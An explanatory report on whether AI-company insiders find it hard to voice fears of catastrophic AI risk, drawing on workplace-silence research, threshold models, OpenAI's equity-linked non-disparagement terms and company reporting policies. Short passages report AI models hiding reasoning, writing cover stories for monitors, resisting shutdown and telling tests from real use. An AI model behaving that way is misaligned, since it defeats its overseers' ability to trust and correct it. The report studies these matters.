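# Is it hard to raise severe AI risk inside technology companies, and do open letters make it easier?

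## The claim that severe AI risk is hard to talk about

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence open letter about human extinction. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

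The Center placed a preamble above the sentence. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that it was more than twice as long as the letter itself. The Center wrote that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public increasingly discuss many kinds of risk from AI, but that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about some of the gravest dangers. It hoped the letter would overcome this obstacle and "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who take such risks seriously.

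The preamble claims that people who worry about the worst outcomes find it hard to say so, and that a joint statement makes it easier, partly by creating common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose that ten engineers on a team all worry about extinction, and someone privately tells each of them that the other nine are worried. Every engineer now knows what the team thinks, but none can be sure that the others know it too, so each may still expect a remark about extinction to startle the others. If all ten sign a public list, that doubt goes away, because each can see the names and knows that the others can see them too.

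Severe AI risk could be hard to talk about even if open letters don't make it easier. A list of famous signatories, for example, does not release an engineer from a contract that limits what they can say. A letter could also reveal how many experts are worried even if none of them had ever had trouble saying so.

The Center did not single out employees of technology companies in the preamble, and it cited no evidence for either claim. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but the poll figure does not measure how hard people find it to talk about that worry. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, came closer to a claim about companies when he told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He added that even people in AI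 wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", a nickname for those who expect catastrophe. Social scientists call this kind of shared misjudgement pluralistic ignorance.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the statement, later told Canadian members of parliament that for most of his time in the field extinction was "considered a taboo topic" and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Both men are well placed to know, but they also had a stake in the letter, and neither was describing rank-and-file staff at an AI company.

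### What severe AI risk is and what insiders know

Severe AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Biased software and job losses can do serious harm, but they fall outside this definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the main ways researchers fear such a catastrophe could happen. People could use AI to design biological weapons or to cripple critical infrastructure. An autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In the worst scenario on the list, AI improves AI faster than humans can understand or contain the process.

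Most of the severe harms people fear from AI have not happened, which makes them awkward to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. Employees face a similar problem. An aircraft mechanic can point to a cracked part, but an AI researcher who fears loss of control usually has a worrying test result and an argument about what a later, stronger system would do. A colleague who has seen the same result can reasonably reject the argument. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

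Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general AI models. Insiders are their current and former employees and contractors. In June 2024, thirteen insiders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how large the risks of different harms are. Outsiders have much less of this information. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of the information that circulates about developers' practices is what the developers deliberately disclose.

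Employees can use AI models that the public can only read about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of "Model 2" for coding, generating data and other tasks, and that it had no current plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Three months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some of these sources thought the problem fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. People with access to the evidence evidently still disagree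 about it, and an insider's alarm does not by itself prove the danger.

### How pay and contracts can keep people quiet

Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units. It usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Vested equity is pay for work already done, so someone who resigns would normally expect to keep it.

A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing a company's non-public information. An engineer who has signed one can say that advanced AI could kill everyone, but not that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public information. A former employee who has signed one can still describe the general danger, but risks breaching the agreement by saying that the company is handling that danger recklessly.

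Either agreement puts more pressure on employees when money depends on it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the insiders' letter to conversations that began with his public account of the refusal, in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

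Stating a general opinion about AI, criticizing one's employer and disclosing non-public evidence thus carry different legal risks, and people can easily mistake freedom to do one for freedom to do all three. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, estimated the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which comes close to criticism of his employer. So senior people at one company can state the general opinion, and at least one of them can go somewhat further. These examples don't show whether a junior engineer at another company could publish a test result.

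### Five audiences and five reasons for silence

The obstacles to raising a concern depend on whether the listener is a manager, the board, a regulator, the press or the public. A confidentiality agreement does not stop an engineer from telling a manager what the company already knows. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objected that such agreements left its signatories able to raise concerns only with the company. Confidentiality agreements therefore cannot explain silence in internal meetings. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) attributes that silence to fear of reputational damage.

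Boards can overrule executives but depend on them for information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) says the resulting gaps in directors' knowledge could be "extremely consequential". Insiders who go to regulators may be unprotected, because whistleblower protection, the legal bar on punishing people for certain reports, centres on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worry insiders break no law. A journalist can keep a source's name out of print, as Mills did. The public may misunderstand what insiders mean. Axios notes that inside a lab a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it as a safety alarm.

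An insider may say nothing to one of these audiences for one or more of five reasons. The simplest is that a contract forbids it. In November 2026, for example, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered Google DeepMind staff who wanted to be released from their confidentiality terms.

Fear of punishment can silence people even when no contract forbids them to speak. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* describes a hypothetical engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The reasons for real dismissals are harder to establish. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported on three workers who said OpenAI had punished them for being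 outspoken about safety. The company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Colleagues who believe the workers may stop speaking up, whichever account is correct. This chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they fear a punishment they have not suffered, does not appear in personnel records.

Fear for reputation is fear of what colleagues and future employers will think. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a labmate at Montreal asking over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He writes that almost everyone he discussed the subject with in those early years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. He kept talking, so his account shows how people reacted when he spoke but doesn't show that others stayed silent.

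People may also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and someone who believes that has little reason to raise them with a manager again. The same belief can lead people to speak to others instead. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions" about AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

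The remaining reason is that the person does not share the concern, which is not a barrier to speaking. When Krueger entered the field, he expected that the experts would have good answers to the extinction argument, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or would not have given the matter much thought. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that it was mostly the last. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors and a founder of modern deep learning, attributed such worries at the time to people reading too much science fiction. The two argued about it on the research group's mailing list, in a thread of 66 replies, 11 of them Bengio's. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Bengio was hiding a fear of extinction. He disagreed openly, and years later he changed his mind and signed the 2023 statement.

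People continued to disagree openly after the statement. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, responded within about a week in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) disputed that extinction was among the most important and urgent problems facing humanity. A month before the statement, Krueger (2023) had asked in *Facing AI extinction* why many researchers dismissed the danger and why more experts were not weighing in. Those questions may have different answers, but they are related. People whose career and wealth depend on a technology have a motive not to think hard about whether it is lethal, and where a subject is taboo, few people will encounter the arguments.

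| Reason for silence | Audiences it affects most | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Press, public, sometimes regulators | The agreement's text covers the concern, and people speak once the company releases them |
| Fear of punishment | Managers, press, public | Penalties follow speech and the employer's other explanation fails, or staff describe this fear in confidence |
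| Fear for reputation | Colleagues, managers, public | People say more anonymously than under their own names, even where the employer has no power over them |
| Belief that it is useless | Managers, board | Worried staff expect no action, and reports rise after one leads to a change |
| Not sharing the concern | All | Anonymous answers show little worry either |

### What would count as a documented basis

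To show that severe AI risk is hard to talk about, the evidence has to establish that the same people are concerned about it, keep that concern from a particular audience, and do so for some reason other than doubt. A survey that records only whether staff have spoken about extinction cannot distinguish people who are afraid to speak from people who are unconvinced of the risk. It also has to record what staff believe, and they have to be able to answer honestly without risk to themselves.

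The source of the evidence matters too. The text of a contract shows what a company demanded, regardless of anyone's motives, but not how many people stayed silent because of it. Campaigners' testimony and companies' denials both come from interested parties. A count of public warnings leaves out anyone who was deterred from giving one. The best evidence would also compare severe risk with other subjects. If engineers are just as reluctant to criticise a launch date, the obstacle is working for a company rather than the topic of extinction.

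Confidential surveys would count against the claim if they showed that few insiders are worried, or that worried insiders routinely tell their managers and suffer no consequences.

Showing that open letters make severe AI risk easier to raise requires evidence that a letter led people to revise their estimate of how many colleagues are worried, or to speak for the first time. Timing alone isn't enough, because the subject was also getting attention elsewhere. Lazar and colleagues called 2023 the year in which extinction risk "went mainstream" and noted that Downing Street had invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Someone who found it easier to raise the subject that summer might have been influenced by the letter or by the wider attention.

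The evidence on whether severe AI risk is hard to raise inside technology companies comes from research on silence in workplaces and groups, from contracts, company policies and laws, from surveys and interviews of AI workers, and from the cases of people who spoke up. The evidence on whether open letters make it easier comes from the letters, their lists of signatories, and records of what the public, governments and companies did afterwards.

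## What research on workplace silence and group behaviour predicts

Long before frontier AI companies existed, management researchers and social psychologists were studying why people keep concerns to themselves. They studied accountants, consultants, healthcare workers, students and married men in Saudi Arabia. None of the studies below took place inside an AI company, so their results suggest what to expect there but don't show how many AI engineers stay silent.

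### What employees keep from their bosses

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with someone above them. Only about half said they were generally comfortable raising concerns where they worked.

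Much of what they kept quiet about was ordinary. The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. Thirty-five percent had kept quiet about flawed processes or ideas for improving them, 22.5 percent about company policies they disagreed with, and 20 percent about ethics or fairness. People at an AI company may therefore stay silent about extinction for reasons that have little to do with the topic.

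Most interviewees gave several reasons for staying silent. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship, 25 percent thought that speaking would be pointless, and 22.5 percent feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Twenty percent did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. No category in the study concerned contracts, so any effect of confidentiality agreements at AI companies would add to these.

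Milliken and colleagues also suggested how being labelled a "complainer" harms an employee. Coworkers trust the person less and leave them out of discussions. The employee then struggles to get cooperation, does the job less well and misses promotions. This can happen without any manager deciding to punish anyone, which makes it hard to address with a law against retaliation.

The 85 percent figure needs some care because it counts anyone who had kept quiet even once, and the interviewees were volunteers, fairly young and recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues thought business students would like to seem outspoken. If so, the true figure would be higher. *Speaking Truth to Power* (2019), a survey report, points to the same bias, since respondents rated their own readiness to speak up above other people's.

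In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) proposed a theory of why silence spreads through a whole workforce, but they did not test it on data. Their shorter version of the argument, *Sounds of Silence*, traces the problem to managers who fear criticism from their staff. Such managers often assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. They ask for little feedback and dislike what they get, so staff conclude that speaking up is risky or useless. Executives who then hear no objections may believe that everyone agrees with them.

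Staff can also misjudge the risk of speaking up. If someone criticises a plan and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, colleagues may blame the criticism. Once the story spreads, many people will believe that the company punishes dissent. Staff can therefore become afraid to speak up even if the company has never punished anybody for it.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for rules about speaking up that people follow without thinking. They started with interviews at a large corporation, ran a survey to see whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere, and then developed questionnaires in two more studies. Edmondson wrote in *The importance of psychological safety* (HR Magazine) that the interviews covered more than 230 employees at all levels of a multinational high-tech company. These employees withheld good ideas as well as bad news.

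Detert and Edmondson identified five such rules:

- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Assume that the boss feels ownership of the way things are done and will take criticism personally.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more often silent, even after the researchers controlled for personality, attitudes and working conditions. The rule about solid data is especially hard to follow when raising severe AI risk, because people worried about what a future model might do rarely have proof or a solution.

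Later tests partly supported the original finding. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Members of the same team tended to share such beliefs, and the shared beliefs helped explain people's motives for silence even after accounting for how open their managers were. In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, Starbuck (2016) found that most of the beliefs predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but only one predicted how much their supervisors said they did. Part of the original finding may therefore reflect how people describe themselves.

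The largest body of evidence comes from Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Silence Golden?*, a meta-analysis of 168 samples with 63,134 employees. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without punishment or embarrassment, accounted for a large part of the variation in silence that the researchers could explain. Factors such as autonomy did more to explain how much people spoke up. Speaking up and silence can have different causes because they are only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.15 in another meta-analysis, *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*. An employee can make many suggestions and still hold back the most important one, and staff at an AI company who argue about most things could still avoid one subject. These findings are correlations, so they do not show that making people feel safer would get them to talk.

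SIOP's *The Bridge*, a column from a professional society of workplace psychologists, suggests that people may keep quiet more often because they expect no result than because they are afraid. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. Whistleblower protection could remove an engineer's fear of dismissal without convincing them that anyone will listen.

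### How a common worry can look rare

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly say something they don't believe because honesty would harm them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that what a person gains or loses from a public statement depends on how it affects the group's decision, how other people react, and the satisfaction of being honest. One person in a large group rarely changes the decision, so people mostly weigh their reputation against that satisfaction. For example, an engineer who privately fears human extinction from AI might laugh along when a manager mocks the idea, to protect their reputation.

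If enough people hide their worries, each of them sees colleagues who seem unworried and wrongly concludes that few others share the concern (pluralistic ignorance). But people can also hide a view they know is common if they fear their boss rather than one another.

Most of the silent employees in Milliken and colleagues' interviews seem to have been in this second position. Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A woman at an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." The researchers did not check these beliefs with the colleagues. If the beliefs were right, most of these employees would have learned nothing new from a list of names, which could have helped them only by letting them speak together. Hendrycks's remark that people in AI thought there were only a handful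 of "doomers" describes the opposite situation. A survey is needed to find out which is closer to the truth in a given company.

Knowing that colleagues are also aware of a problem can even make people less likely to raise it. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue that employees leave it to one another to tell the manager, much as bystanders at an accident each assume that someone else has called an ambulance. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three studies, people were less willing to speak up when others also knew of the problem. The result held after the researchers controlled for how safe people felt and whether they thought speaking up would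 make a difference.

This complicates the Center for AI Safety's hope that common knowledge would make concerns easier to voice. Once hundreds of colleagues have signed a letter, an engineer may feel safer mentioning severe risk over lunch but less need to take a specific worry to a manager. If that worry is about one model's test results, a general letter cannot replace talking to the manager.

### What an ally or a corrected belief can change

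In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch sat a student down with a group of other young men and asked each in turn which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that the 123 students went along with the group's wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

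Asch then told one member of the group to give the right answer. With this ally, students made a quarter as many errors. But when the ally joined the majority partway through, students then gave in about as often as those who had faced a unanimous group from the start.

The kind of ally who helps seems to depend on the question. Allen and Levine (1969), in *Consensus and Conformity*, found that on questions of fact, any dissenter made people more independent of the majority, even one whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's. On matters of opinion, only a partner who shared the person's own view had this effect. Severe AI risk is largely a matter of judgement, so a colleague who criticises the company over copyright may be little help to someone who fears losing control of AI.

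Asch's result has not held everywhere. Perrin and Spencer (1980), in *The Asch Effect*, repeated the experiment with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry and saw one conforming answer in 396 trials. They later tested young men on probation in groups otherwise made up of probation officers, and found about as much conformity as Asch had. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, tested 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 percent, close to Asch's. The error rate fell to 25 percent when they paid for correct answers, and people conformed 38 percent of the time when the questions were about politics.

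The British results suggest that staff at an AI company might rarely conform, since they have much the same training as the students who hardly conformed. But they might conform more in meetings that include people who control their pay and promotion, because those meetings are more like the room full of probation officers.

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, changed what people believed about others. This is closer to what an open letter does than Asch's work, which changed what people heard from others. The researchers brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30, and asked each in private whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 percent agreed, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their own session did.

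The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

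This is good evidence that pluralistic ignorance can keep people from acting, and that telling them how many others share their view can lead some of them to act. Most of the men who were given the correct figure still took the gift card, though. Those who did act could do so privately, whereas an engineer who signs an open letter does so in view of their employer.

Other attempts to correct people's beliefs have worked less well, or backfired. Students often overestimate their classmates' drinking, and universities have tried to reduce drinking by telling them how much their classmates really drink. Foxcroft and colleagues (2015) reviewed 70 trials of this approach for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, and judged the effects too small to matter in practice. For *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) told some Hong Kong students how many fellow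 students planned to join an anti-government march. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go. They apparently felt the march could do without them, much like the employees in Hussain and colleagues' studies who left it to others to tell the boss.

### Ten employees and one letter

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled how such individual choices add up. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will, because the benefits of joining then outweigh the drawbacks. In one of his examples, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and it grows until all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would riot. The two crowds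 have almost identical thresholds, but nobody could tell that from their behaviour.

Suppose ten employees of an AI company all worry about severe risk and would like to say so publicly. Their thresholds, meaning how many of the others must speak before they will, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody goes first and all ten stay silent.

An organiser then collects their names privately and promises to publish all ten or none. Anyone whose name is published will appear beside nine others, which is enough even for the most cautious person, who needs nine. All ten are therefore willing to sign, although none of them has become more worried or braver.

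The same check works for any group once the thresholds are ordered from lowest to highest. On a letter with *k* names, each signer sees *k* − 1 others, so everyone is content if the *k*th threshold is no higher than *k* − 1. The largest *k* that meets this condition is the length of the longest list the organiser can publish.

Suppose next that the three most cautious employees raise their thresholds from 7, 8 and 9 to 12, perhaps because they have families to support or visas that depend on the job. Each has only nine colleagues, so a letter signed only by this group can never reach their threshold.

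| Names on the letter | Others each signer sees | Highest threshold among them, original group | Highest threshold among them, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

The letter now stops at seven names. A reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the other three employees are not worried. If those three also count people outside their company, three signatures from elsewhere are enough to get them to sign, since nine colleagues and three outsiders make twelve.

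The original ten could all speak up without a letter. If the two people with thresholds of 1 agree to speak up together, the person with threshold 2 follows, then the person with threshold 3, and so on to the last. But a gap in the thresholds can stop this chain. If the threshold of 2 were 3 instead, only the first two people would speak up. A letter with all ten names, collected privately before release, would still satisfy everyone's threshold.

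Telling each employee privately about the others might not work, because it does not create common knowledge. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), a book about public ceremonies, Michael Chwe explains how a lack of common knowledge can stop people from acting. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two employees with thresholds of 1, each hear in confidence that the other will speak if they do. Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard this, so she may expect him to say nothing and leave her to speak alone. Ben reasons the same way, and both keep quiet. Telling them both in the same room would solve the problem.

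A letter solves this differently, because the organiser can agree to publish Ana's name only alongside Ben's. She then doesn't have to guess what he knows. The common knowledge comes later, when everyone reads the published list. Until then, the signers have to trust the organiser to keep the list private. If it leaks with three names on it, each signer is exposed with only two others, which may be fewer than they agreed to.

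### When a letter should help and when it should fail

An open letter should help most when many people share a concern but underestimate how many of their colleagues share it. They then learn from the letter what their colleagues think, as participants in the Riyadh study learned from the researchers, and those who sign don't have to speak up alone. If people already know that their colleagues are worried, the letter has only the second benefit.

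That is useful only if signing becomes safer as more people sign. Suppose an employer is willing to dismiss two people over a letter and chooses them at random. Someone who signs alone is certain to be dismissed, but each of ten signers has a one-in-five chance. If the employer is willing to dismiss all ten, or can take back equity from everyone who signs, signing together makes nobody safer. In terms of the example, everyone who fears that punishment has a threshold higher than the number of colleagues who could sign. The threat has this effect as long as staff believe it, even if the employer never carries it out.

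A letter should also fail when few people share the concern. If only three of the ten employees are worried, an honest letter has at most three names, and it shows the whole company how isolated they are. Someone who expected more support may speak up less afterwards. The letter will have informed colleagues accurately but made the subject harder to raise.

Signatures can also overstate concern. Preference falsification follows social pressure in either direction, so if most of a team has signed, the last few may add their names to avoid awkward questions. A long list of signatures is therefore better evidence of what people are willing to say than of what they believe. Comparing it with anonymous answers from the same staff would show how much the two differ.

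Other people keep quiet because they think speaking up won't change anything. A letter can persuade them that others share their concerns, but they may still expect managers to ignore it. The employer's response matters more to them than the number of signatures, and a letter that gets no response could confirm their view.

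## What contracts, company policies and laws say about speaking up

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, according to a passage of her article that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

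Companies often offer departing employees extra money in return for silence, and those who decline are no worse off. OpenAI's departure letter instead gave employees 60 days to sign a release or risk losing all their vested equity. They could also lose it if they signed and later broke the terms. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox such a threat was "egregious and unusual".

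OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, according to AIWI, but outsiders did not know how restrictive they were until Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a quiet former employee was content or had signed away the right to complain.

Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that the equity at stake, nearly $2 million, made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He explained that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

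### How OpenAI and Anthropic changed their terms

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article. The next day Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken any back, and that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then obtained documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. The signatures don't prove that Altman had read the clause, but they do show that the threat was part of the company's formal terms.

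In a memo to former employees, OpenAI promised to let them keep their equity and to release them from non-disparagement obligations, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the old agreement, and five of them have disclosed that OpenAI released them.

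These documents prove that OpenAI made earned pay conditional on silence, but they don't show how many of the 500 would otherwise have criticised the company, or how many would have done so over severe AI risk.

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) sets out what they alleged about the company's agreements:

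- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret the agreements that contained these violations.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

AIWI found no public record of any action by the SEC, so these remain allegations.

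Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. After a public discussion of its severance agreements in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms since 1 June. He said that Anthropic would not enforce those terms and that people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had. Nothing in AIWI's account suggests that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

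Anthropic has since made this a standing promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risk. It says it will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the signer may still raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists. The promise covers criticism but leaves confidentiality agreements in place.

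OpenAI uses non-disparagement clauses only when they are mutual, according to its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The company also said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but make exceptions for reports to managers and regulators. In a statement published with its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and cited national security as a reason. Most former employees may therefore criticise the company, but publishing its test results could still break a contract.

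Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir about the company. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stopped her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. The Future of Life Institute reports that she faces $50,000 for each breach, and that the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law, found earlier confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at Meta illegal. Her case did not arise from a warning about severe AI risk, but it shows that a company can still use such a clause.

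### How companies handle a report

Most frontier AI companies give employees some way to report a danger internally. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Their options include going to a manager, the compliance team or an anonymous hotline. They may also report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the company promises not to retaliate. But OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

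OpenAI treats reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. If someone reports fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to find out whether anyone broke a rule. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days.

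If an engineer at OpenAI reports that a new model is dangerous, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision about the model with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI specifies that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The company tells the engineer when the review has ended, but it does not have to decide whether she was right.

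A reasonable argument for this is that an investigator can find out who leaked a document more easily than whether a future model will escape human control. OpenAI also points out that people can disagree about safety in good faith. But the process offers little to an employee who already believes the decision makers have the information and are ignoring it.

Anthropic's published procedure is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the company's scaling policy. According to a review by AIWI, policies that Anthropic had not made public dealt with other wrongdoing. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the scaling policy, or to an executive outside that officer's team. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, the possible recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly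 and to update the board every quarter on the reports it receives.

Anthropic also promises to give at least 200 employees the full versions of its reports on catastrophic risk. These employees can compare the public version with the original and object internally if it leaves out something important, but the policy does not give them permission to publish the missing passages.

The Future of Life Institute scored companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The table gives the scores for five companies.

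| Company | Has it published a policy? | Average policy score | Exceptions to secrecy and non-disparagement terms | Protection for going to the press | Measures of whether the channel works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | No, but Google has a public code of conduct | 5.6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
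| Meta | In part | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are rough. Google DeepMind got full marks for protecting people who go to the press, although it has not published a policy that outsiders could check. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though its hotline provides this, according to its own policy. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute, from late 2025, xAI was asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered and selected only violations of law. An xAI employee worried about a catastrophic risk that broke no law therefore could not rely on the policy.

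The zeros in the last column matter more than small differences in the averages. They mean the institute found no evidence that any of the nine companies it examined regularly measured outcomes, delays, retaliation or the satisfaction of people who had made reports. Warren and her colleague had asked OpenAI for some of this information in August 2024, including how many reports its hotline had received, how many reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. Without such figures, an unused hotline could mean that staff have few concerns or that they don't trust it.

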